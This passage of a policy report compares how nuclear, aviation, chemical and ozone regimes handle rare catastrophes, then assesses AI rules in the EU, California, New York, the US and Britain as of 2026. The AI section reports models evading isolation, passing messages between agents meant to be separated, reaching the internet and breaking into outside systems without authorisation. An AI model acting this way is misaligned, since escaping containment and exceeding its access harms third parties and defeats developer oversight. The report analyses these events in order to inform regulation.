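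In earlier experiments, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that doubt about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference, whereas doubt about where the threshold lay destroyed cooperation. They then looked for the point at which it breaks down. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, put 500 German students into groups of ten. The game ran as follows:

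1. Each player had €11 to spend on chips for the group, plus €20 set aside to cover losses. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each.
2. Every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players, whoever had bought it.
3. Players announced a target for the group and a personal pledge. Neither was binding.
4. They bought their chips once, without seeing what the others were buying.
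5. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15.

When the threshold was 150 chips, each player's fair share was 15. That cost €6 and left each player €16.50 better off than if nobody had bought any.

With an uncertain threshold, the temptation to cheat depends on the width of the range. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 payment. If the threshold could be anywhere within a range of $W$ chips, one more chip cuts the chance of disaster by $1/W$, which is worth $15/W$ euros to the buyer. Buying is therefore worthwhile only if

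$$\frac{15}{W} \ge 0.95 \;\Rightarrow\; W \le 15.8$$

| Threshold | Value to the buyer of one more chip's safety | Result in ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 if it completes the total | Eight avoided catastrophe |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | Four were certain to avoid it; six had at least a 30% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None avoided it |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None avoided it |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | One reduced the risk by 7%; the rest not at all |

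Cooperation collapsed almost exactly where the formula predicted. Even in the widest range, an expensive chip was worth €2 to the group, twice its price, so the players were failing to buy something they all wanted. When the threshold was known, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but only 18% did so in the widest range.

Nordhaus might answer that real governments have decades to react as the evidence improves. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people in Australia, who played ten rounds in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could pay up to $4 a round into a common account. If the account ended below the threshold, everyone lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that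 it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

| What players knew | Groups that paid in at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 | 70% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. But with only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 30% and 70% could be chance. Only two of the ten groups that received the precise warning reached $132, the amount needed to be safe, though this would have cost each player just $22. Warnings seem to help if they are precise, but scientists are far from locating a climate tipping point to within 10%.

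The experiments used students playing for a few euros, whereas countries differ in wealth and in what they stand to lose, negotiate for years, and can punish each other. The experiments provide their strongest evidence about incentives, because a simple formula predicted where cooperation would fail. They are weaker evidence of how often real negotiations would fail, since the players had no way to write a treaty.

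### Making cooperation worthwhile

Negotiators in Montreal did not know of any threshold either. The ozone treaty worked because the largest user of CFCs would have gained even by acting alone, and because trade restrictions and the Multilateral Fund made joining worthwhile for countries that would not have. Barrett and Dannenberg similarly conclude that a treaty needs its own penalties when the threshold is too uncertain for fear of crossing it to make countries cooperate, and they give Montreal's trade restrictions as the example.

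The Paris Agreement has no such penalties. Each country chooses its own target and must report on its progress, but nothing happens if it misses the target. The lack of penalties helped bring in almost every country, and projected warming has fallen since 2015, partly because clean energy became cheaper. But without penalties, the United States could also leave with almost no consequences.

In 2015 Nordhaus proposed a "climate club", whose members would adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, voluntary agreements did not last, but a tariff of a few per cent was enough to get most of the world to join at a carbon price of $25 a tonne. At $100 a tonne, even much higher tariffs often failed, because staying out saved countries more than the tariffs cost them. The model left out retaliation, a serious omission because a trade war could cost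 members more than it cost non-members.

The European Union has since taken a smaller step in this direction. Importers owe a carbon charge on steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser and a few other goods brought in since January 2026, minus any carbon price the maker has already paid at home. An exporting country can therefore keep the money by taxing carbon itself, and Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to Europe, has been preparing its own carbon market. But the charge covers few goods, so countries that sell little of them to Europe have hardly any new reason to cut emissions.

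## Which institutional habits the better-managed cases share

Seven institutional habits recur in the cases that went comparatively well, from nuclear reactors to the ozone layer. Each was missing or weak in at least one case that went badly. But each has also failed somewhere, so a habit being common among good regulators does not prove that it works.

| Habit | Where it was present | Where it was missing or weak | Where it existed and failed |
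|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator that does not promote the industry | British offshore oil after 1990: no second Piper Alpha | Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima; the US offshore agency before Macondo | The NRC let Davis-Besse postpone the inspection that would have found a hole in the reactor's lid |
| Burden of proof on the developer | Europe's REACH law: data on more than 20,000 chemicals | The 1976 US chemicals law: fewer than 200 tested by order in 29 years | The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft missed the fire danger |
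| Explicit risk targets with margins | French reactors after 2011: equipment that can survive more than the design flood | US offshore management rule: no required level of risk | Blayais had a 1,000-year flood standard, but it left out waves |
| Independent challenge | French state experts checked EDF's flood studies, and EDF raised its defences | Nobody at Japan's regulator checked the tsunami estimates for Fukushima | The Nimrod's independent adviser approved the safety case without checking it properly |
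| Reporting of near misses | Norway's offshore study: large gas leaks fell by about two-thirds | A 1977 warning from Davis-Besse did not reach Three Mile Island | Japanese experts knew about Blayais but did not re-examine their own flood defences |
| Peer pressure backed by law | INPO and the NRC: far fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns | The Paris Agreement: no penalty for missing a target or leaving | Illegal CFC-11 production in China despite the ozone treaty |
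| Rules that tighten or relax on evidence | The ozone treaty's faster phase-outs; NIH's relaxed rules on recombinant DNA | Europe's law on engineered crops: eight years to respond to a ruling on gene editing | The ozone treaty still exempts industrial chemicals that leak far more than negotiators assumed |

### How strong the evidence is for each habit

Peer pressure seems to work better when it is backed by penalties. The best single comparison is the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, where complaints from INPO, the industry's self-regulator, had little effect until the NRC shut the plant. The owner and the complaints were the same before and after, so the NRC's order probably made the difference. The ozone treaty, which penalises countries that stay out, has also worked better than climate treaties, which don't, but that may be partly because CFCs were much cheaper to replace than fossil fuels.

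Revising rules as the evidence changes is also well supported. The first version of the ozone treaty would not have stopped chlorine from building up in the atmosphere, but later versions did. NIH's revisions are better evidence that this habit lowers costs than that it improves safety, because the hazard turned out to be small.

Putting the burden of proof on companies clearly produces information, but nobody has shown how much illness or how many accidents it prevents. Independent challenge and near-miss reporting seem to depend on each other, because a report is useful only if someone with the power to act takes it seriously. Japan, for example, had information about the near miss at the Blayais nuclear plant in France but lacked independent challenge.

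The case for numerical targets is weaker than their popularity suggests. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In these industries, it finds, governments commonly define the acceptable risk and companies must show that they meet it. The paper credits such frameworks with making nuclear power and aviation safe. But Behrens and Özcan chose four industries with well-developed systems and did not compare them with industries that lacked one. They also say operators must meet the NRC's benchmark for core damage, although it is not a legal limit on individual plants. None of the cases above demonstrates that a target reduced accidents by itself.

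The evidence that a regulator needs to be independent is mixed. After the Kielland rig capsized in 1980, Norway had no other offshore disaster on that scale, although one directorate both managed oil resources and policed safety until 2004. France began strengthening flood defences at its nuclear plants while its nuclear regulator still answered partly to the industry minister, and the Onagawa nuclear plant survived the 2011 tsunami under the same captured regulator as Fukushima. Independence probably helps, but a regulator also needs the will and the expertise to stop a profitable activity.

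### Whether the habits caused the results

Luck could produce much of this pattern. Governments usually adopt these habits after a disaster, and a rare disaster seldom repeats soon, whatever the government does. Suppose a country suffers a certain kind of disaster once every 30 years on average and responds with a worthless reform. The chance of no repeat in the next 20 years is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{30}\right)^{20} \approx 0.51$$

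so about half of all worthless reforms would look successful two decades later.

Industries also learn with practice, and reforms tend to be made several at a time, as they were after Three Mile Island and Piper Alpha. The accident record therefore cannot show which change mattered.

Wealth is another possible cause, since rich countries can afford good inspectors and good equipment. It may explain part of the difference between Union Carbide's plants in Bhopal and West Virginia, but it can't explain why Fukushima flooded and Onagawa did not, or why the United States had the Macondo blowout.

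Relying on famous disasters creates a subtler problem, because inquiries look for missing safeguards after something has gone wrong and nearly always find some. Finding a captured regulator behind six disasters in ten would be weak evidence that capture contributes to disasters if six in ten regulators of accident-free industries were captured too. Nobody holds inquiries into those industries to find out. The near misses at Blayais and the Elgin gas platform help a little, because they show how weak the defences can be in places that escaped disaster.

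Events at Peach Bottom, at Blayais and in the ozone negotiations can be traced in detail. In each case, someone outside the company had good information, could challenge the company's account, and could impose consequences. At least one of these elements was missing at Fukushima, on the Nimrod project and at Macondo. This suggests that the habits work in combination and that adopting only one may achieve very little. But this pattern was fitted to a handful of cases after the fact, and testing it properly would require an industry with many more accidents.

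### Airliners and the one-in-a-billion target

Commercial aviation comes closest to handling rare catastrophic risks well. In 1929 there were 51 fatal commercial crashes, about one for every million miles flown. The sociologist John Downer calculates in *Book Review* that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 a year. He has spent much of his career studying how aviation became so safe and whether other industries can copy it.

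Regulators require manufacturers to show that any failure of an aircraft system that would be catastrophic is extremely improbable, meaning less than about one in a billion per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the figure comes from. Aircraft systems were causing about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and regulators wanted fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal crash, and divided the target equally:

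$$\frac{10^{-7}}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

The target therefore began with an accident record, which most of the hazards in this report lack. It also depends on a round guess that an aircraft has 100 such failures. If it had 1,000, and each just met the target, systems would cause ten accidents per 10 million hours, worse than the record the target was supposed to improve.

No test can confirm a failure rate that low, because a single test system would have to run without failure for more than 114,000 years (Downer 2017, *The Aviation Paradox*). Engineers instead test the parts and rely on redundancy, meaning spares that take over when something fails. The benefit depends on the spares failing independently, as it does with a reactor's backup generators. If each of two computers fails once in 100,000 hours and one failure in 1,000 has a cause that disables both, the pair fails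 about once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as the target allows.

A single cause can disable a system and all its backups at once, as in June 1982, when volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways jumbo jet over Indonesia. The crew glided for several minutes before restarting them. Downer (2009) argues in *When Failure is an Option* that, for reasons like this, regulators' calculations predict the effects of redundancy imperfectly.

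Even tests of individual parts involve guesswork. To test whether an engine can survive a bird strike, engineers fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, and they still argue about the species, number and speed. These small doubts matter little when a machine has to work for 1,000 hours, but they could easily undermine a claim about its reliability over a billion hours.

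### Downer's explanation

These calculations are doubtful, but most airliner types have flown enough to check them, and their records fit the predictions. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer argues that regulators can predict the reliability of a new airliner because it closely resembles earlier ones. They know how often those failed, and they check that the changes will not make the new one less reliable. On this view, the calculations are mostly a formal justification for what experience has already shown.

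Stable design and the study of failures make this possible. Although electronic flight controls and composite materials promised large fuel savings, manufacturers put them in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Failures can reveal weaknesses that tests miss. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, investigators traced the problem to metal fatigue around openings in the fuselage, where square corners concentrated the stress. The lesson still applies because later airliners have kept the same basic structure.

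Concorde is Downer's main example of what happens without stable design. The supersonic airliner needed new wings, alloys and landing gear, and only 14 entered service. It had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights. An airliner that crashes once in a million flights would have about a 5% chance of at least one crash in that many flights. This supports Downer, but one accident is weak evidence, and this one began with a strip of metal that another airline's plane had dropped on the runway. However, a burst tyre had already punctured a Concorde's fuel tank at Washington in 1979, so the fatal crash was also a failure to learn enough from a near miss.

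A harder objection is that "stable" is loosely defined. Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found that many aviation engineers considered the move to composites a radical change. Downer acknowledges their research but counts the move as cautious because composites already had years of military use. If an innovation counts as cautious whenever it works and radical whenever it fails, no case could disprove the theory. The theory would be more convincing with a measure of novelty that researchers could apply before an aircraft enters service.

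Aviation regulators have far more operating experience to draw on than nuclear regulators do. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, or 175 million hours. Airliners fly that many hours in roughly three years, and they are much more alike than reactors are. Nuclear regulators must therefore rely on tests and models that they can't check against experience the way aviation regulators can.

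Downer concludes that nobody can objectively know the probability of a meltdown, and that reactors are probably less reliable than official assessments predict. This implies planning seriously for accidents, for example by building fewer reactors on one site and preparing for larger evacuations. Such planning seems sensible for any rare catastrophe with survivors to protect, because it helps even if the probability estimate is wrong, though it offers less for disasters that nobody could contain.

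### The 737 MAX and delegated review

A stable design can make a dangerous change look routine. The Boeing 737 MAX was the twelfth variation on an aircraft that regulators first approved in 1967, so on Downer's account it should have been unusually safe. But Boeing fitted larger engines in a new position, which changed how the plane handled, and added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS acted on a reading from a single sensor. In 2018 and 2019 faulty readings triggered it on two flights, and both planes crashed.

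*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, found that Boeing had not classified its MCAS software as critical to safety. That classification would have brought closer scrutiny from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing also left most pilots unaware that the software existed. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic.

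Some of the people who should have caught these problems worked for Boeing, because the FAA lets selected company employees check designs on its behalf. One of these employees raised concerns in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, but the concerns stayed inside the company. FAA managers had also overruled their own specialists on other Boeing designs after the company objected. In a draft FAA survey that the committee cites, 49% of the employees who responded thought the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% named fear of retribution as a reason people did not report them.

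The FAA has delegated work for decades, including those in which flying became very safe, so delegation alone does not explain the failure. It delegates because manufacturers' engineers know more about their aircraft than officials can. In *Watching the Watchmaker*, Downer (2009) calls this "regulating the social in lieu of the technical", meaning that officials who cannot judge every design in detail judge the engineers instead. That can work if the engineers answer to the regulator. The FAA used to appoint many of them directly, but rules from 2005 allowed companies to choose and manage them.

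The MAX case is a serious warning that the habits in the table can fail, because aviation had most of them. Congress had removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996. Manufacturers had to demonstrate safety against a numerical target. Since 1976, pilots had been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. After the first MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but let the planes fly while Boeing worked on one. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

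In 2020, Congress tightened the rules by giving the FAA the power to approve the company employees who act on its behalf and barring companies from interfering with them. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) also puts more emphasis on documenting how systems can fail and how quickly pilots will respond.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts. Downer considers this especially worrying in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, because ordinary rules and inspections should catch a missing bolt. Harder decisions, such as whether a change counts as minor, depend on a company's judgement, and no rule can fully define them. In September 2025 the FAA nevertheless let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX planes in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing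 them in the other weeks.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow would not have expected better habits to solve the problem. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable, though rare, in systems with two properties. The first is complexity, meaning parts can affect each other in ways that operators don't expect or can't see. The second is tight coupling, meaning one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. A reactor has both properties, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department seldom brings down the rest.

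Perrow gave two reasons why organisations cannot eliminate accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems through better management. First, adding safety devices makes a system more complex and creates new ways for it to fail. Second, complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgement, but tight coupling requires everyone to follow central orders immediately.

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* has influenced fields well beyond engineering. *Sudden Unexpected Death and the Mammalian Dive Response*, a medical paper that applies his theory to the human body, quotes his forecast that a nuclear meltdown was "more like one chance in the next decade" than one in a million a year. Chernobyl followed within two years. At the world's observed accident rate, about 400 reactors would have a 45% chance of at least one meltdown in a decade, so the forecast was reasonable as well as lucky. Perrow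 was less successful with genetic engineering, which he placed among the technologies that governments should restrict.

Researchers at Berkeley replied with studies of organisations that seemed to run dangerous systems with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that such organisations can combine the two kinds of management that Perrow thought incompatible. On a carrier, officers normally give the orders, but even a junior sailor who sees something wrong can stop a landing. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's summary of the school's central belief, that well-designed organisations can "compensate for well-known human frailties". According to *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*, these organisations look for early signs of trouble, invite doubt and minority opinions, and do not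 treat past success as a guarantee.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that this advice is of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. The organisations that the Berkeley group studied may have been safe partly because their systems were less tightly coupled than a reactor. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep planes far apart so that one mistake does not immediately cause another.

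Most of the disasters in this report do not fit Perrow's theory well either. Fukushima and Bhopal were complex systems, but their operators had neglected dangers that someone had already identified. That leaves more room for better management than Perrow allowed. *Anatomy of a disaster* (Downer, 2010) adds another category, the "epistemic accident", in which engineers follow good practice but a reasonable belief turns out to be false. Its example is an Aloha Airlines jet that lost part of its roof in 1988. Unlike Perrow's normal accidents, epistemic accidents should become rarer as engineers learn from them.

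### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. Declassified archives revealed many close calls in a record that had seemed to favour the high-reliability school because it contained no accidental nuclear explosion or accidental war.

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

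A bomber crash near Thule, Greenland, in 1968 illustrates Perrow's point about safety devices. The Air Force kept a bomber circling over an early-warning radar there so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. The bomber, which carried four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber and seen signs of a nuclear explosion. They could easily have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack, the kind of false alarm the bomber was there to prevent.

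Sagan concluded that the evidence supported Perrow more than the high-reliability school. Defenders of that school can answer that no weapon exploded and no war began, so the remaining safeguards worked. Counting close calls cannot settle the dispute, because in each one some safeguards failed and others worked.

The evidence about learning is more useful, because the theories make different predictions about it. A highly reliable organisation should study its close calls and correct their causes. But the archives contain many cases in which military commands blamed individuals, kept incidents secret or reported that the system had worked well. Near-miss reporting in general is least dependable where secrecy is greatest and where an honest report could end someone's career.

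### Why reform usually follows disaster

Many of the habits in the table spread only after people had died. Behrens and Özcan note that the United States introduced safety procedures for federal dams in 1978, after several major failures. Before a disaster, companies know exactly what a new rule will cost them, but the people it would save do not know who they are. A disaster attracts public attention and produces evidence about what went wrong. *Policy Shock* (2017), a collection of studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes, finds that responses to these events range from cosmetic changes to reorganised agencies and tighter standards.

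Reform does not reliably follow a crisis and can happen without one. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), the book's closing chapter, points out that mass shootings and Hurricane Katrina arguably produced no significant regulatory change in the United States, while no crisis preceded the 1990 programme against acid rain. The book includes only cases in which some reform followed a crisis, so it can show how crises change rules but not how often they do. The 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research, the American ban on CFC sprays and REACH also came without a sudden disaster. In the first two cases, scientists had described a specific danger and a practical way to reduce it.

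Who investigates a disaster partly determines what a government learns from it. In *Introduction*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) observe that regulators, legislators, campaign groups and scholars all offer explanations, and many of them have a policy or a reputation to defend. A chapter of *Policy Shock*, *Institutional Mechanisms for Investigating the Regulatory Implications of a Major Crisis* (2017), covers two alternatives, a temporary commission of inquiry and a permanent safety board. The book favours setting up expert investigators before a crisis.

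A temporary commission can examine the whole system, including ministers and regulators, and it has the public's attention. Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha persuaded the government to replace the offshore regulator. But a commission usually disbands after it reports. When the Interior Department weakened or ignored several recommendations after the Macondo blowout, the presidential commission had disbanded and could not officially object.

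A permanent investigation board can follow a problem for years. In 1991 a Boeing 737 crashed in Colorado, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, could not find the cause. Another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994. In 1996 the pilots of a third briefly lost control but landed safely, so investigators could interview them and examine an intact aircraft. The board concluded that a valve could jam and turn the rudder the wrong way, and the FAA ordered a redesign. A temporary commission on the 1991 crash would probably have closed long before the 1996 incident that helped explain it.

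Permanent boards can still become too close to the companies whose technical help they need, and most start work only after something has gone wrong. They also can't force regulators to act, as the Chemical Safety Board's long-unanswered recommendations show.

Reform in the months after a disaster can also be hasty. Germany's decision to close its reactors after Fukushima probably cost far more lives than it saved. Wiener's *Risk Regulation and Future Learning* (2017) warns that reacting to a vivid crisis without careful study can lead to unwise rules. It points to research on "planned adaptation", in which governments decide in advance to review a rule as evidence arrives. The ozone treaty is probably the best working example, since its scientific panels report at least every four years, even when nothing has gone wrong.

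## How AI rules and company practice compare in 2026

No law requires a licence to build or release a frontier AI model, whereas nuclear reactors need one. Developers are instead subject to a European law, a few American state laws, occasional federal intervention and their own safety policies. Most of these were new or untested in July 2026, when the industry had a serious near miss.

While testing how well its models could hack, OpenAI reduced their safeguards and tried to cut them off from the internet. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the models used an internal software store to pass messages between agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. They also reached the internet through the store and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had told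 them to attack it. The model most involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

Some OpenAI staff may have had an earlier warning. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) reports that safety experts who investigated the breach found that staff had noticed unusual communication between agents during tests in May but let training continue. If so, this resembles the unheeded warning from Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island.

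### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the model's large-scale risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Like Europe's chemicals law, REACH, the Act requires companies to supply the evidence but not to wait for approval.

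A code of practice fills in the details. Companies that sign it promise to define levels of risk, decide in advance which are acceptable, leave a safety margin and not proceed if the risk is too high. They must also send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time they release the model. In most cases they must bring in outside evaluators. The code sets goals rather than detailed procedures, but it lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. British offshore operators have less freedom, because the law requires them to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

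Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the code, while Meta did not, as Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, reports. Companies that refuse must still obey the Act and can expect more questions from the AI Office, which has three main powers:

1. It can demand documents about a model and its training.
2. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code.
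3. If it finds a breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk, it can require changes, restrict the model, or order the company to withdraw or recall it.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer must first document the risk, but the burden of proof then shifts to officials, who must justify any recall.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. A revision of the Act that took effect days before that date delayed the rules for many "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It did not delay the new enforcement powers over general-purpose models (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

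The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) gives a slightly later date. More than 30 companies received one. The office also questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In September a spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The enforcement known so far consists of requests for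 information.

The Act may not cover the Hugging Face breach. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, and the main model in the breach was one of these. Signatories to the code agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law. Nuclear regulators do not have this problem, because an operator needs their permission before loading fuel.

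Staffing is another weakness. Christoph calls the unit that oversees the riskiest models small and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people by 2030. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had about 2,800 employees in 2025 for fewer than 100 power reactors. A panel of 60 independent experts helps the AI Office and can alert it to a dangerous model without being asked. The NRC's advisory committee is losing some of its freedom to raise concerns on its own initiative.

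### California and New York

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold, and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The total includes later training, so the law covers a model that starts with 8 × 10²⁵ calculations and receives another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve its reasoning.

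The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
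- a model evading the control of its developer or user

That is the scale of a large industrial accident. Piper Alpha, which killed 167 people, would easily have passed the threshold. The catastrophes that Shulman and Thornley study are at least 100 million times larger than the threshold. The definition also sets no numerical limit on the probability of harm, so it is not a risk target like the NRC's benchmark for core damage. Each large developer must publish its own framework for assessing and reducing these risks, and the state can penalise it for not following that framework.

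The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It covered harm to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage, and it banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of either. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes, which lawmakers adopted in 2026. The final version follows California's definition and drops the ban, so New York, like California, cannot stop a release. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

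State fines are small. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for a repeat offence. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million. If a precaution costs $50 million, only the European fine could make skipping it more expensive than taking it.

The Hugging Face breach is a good test of the reporting rules. California's list of reportable incidents includes deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and any harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true. Nobody reported injuries in the breach, so the relevant item is probably the last on the list, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. That item excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so lawyers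 could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies.

The European code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone was hurt, but it applies only to models the Act covers. Norway's offshore regulator has a much simpler rule and counts every gas leak above a fixed size, whether or not the gas ignites. AI has no equivalent of the Chemical Safety Board. After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called companies' voluntary reports "insufficient" and now wants mandatory reporting with a power to investigate.

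### The federal framework and the June withdrawal

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, it told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and to design a framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review. Developers who take part give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, nevertheless sees the test as groundwork for a mandatory system, since regulators would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous.

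Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable. The action, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, forced Anthropic to withdraw the models from the public. Access returned on July 1. In the meantime, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

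In *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing. The administration finished the framework in August but still hadn't published it in October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that strongly opposes Trump. But a writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached the same view by June, calling the order a de facto "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

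"Licensing" is a fair description of how the government treated these releases. The main objection, that the order creates no duty to apply and OpenAI agreed to the limits, carries little weight because OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its best product for 19 days. But the procedure falls short of licensing. A company that applies to the NRC can read the requirements, see a schedule and challenge a refusal, while AI developers apparently have to satisfy officials without knowing what they must show.

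The need for some power to stop a release is less disputed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary but notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that officials who control a company's access to its customers could demand other concessions, including over its models' output. Any licensing system carries that risk, but published criteria and independent courts reduce it.

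The legal basis for the June action also looks weak. An essay for the Harvard Law Review argues that export-control law is a strained fit for it, partly because in 2025 the government rescinded the rule that would have covered AI models directly. The legal site Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system without a law behind it. Mills reports that in September two Democratic senators, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, proposed a permanent AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The board would have a firmer legal basis, but it would sit in a department that also promotes American technology exports.

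### Britain's testers and the Manchester Compact

Britain has expert testers but no regulator for frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute examines models, sometimes before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. On December 1, 2026, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models had no safeguards or human defenders to get past, and a mistake in the setup gave them extra access.

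The closest older parallel to Britain's AI Security Institute is IRSN, the French institute that used to examine nuclear plants and publish its opinions. IRSN advised a regulator that could shut a reactor, but the British institute can only report its findings to companies, ministers and the public. It can't compel a company to grant access or act on a warning.

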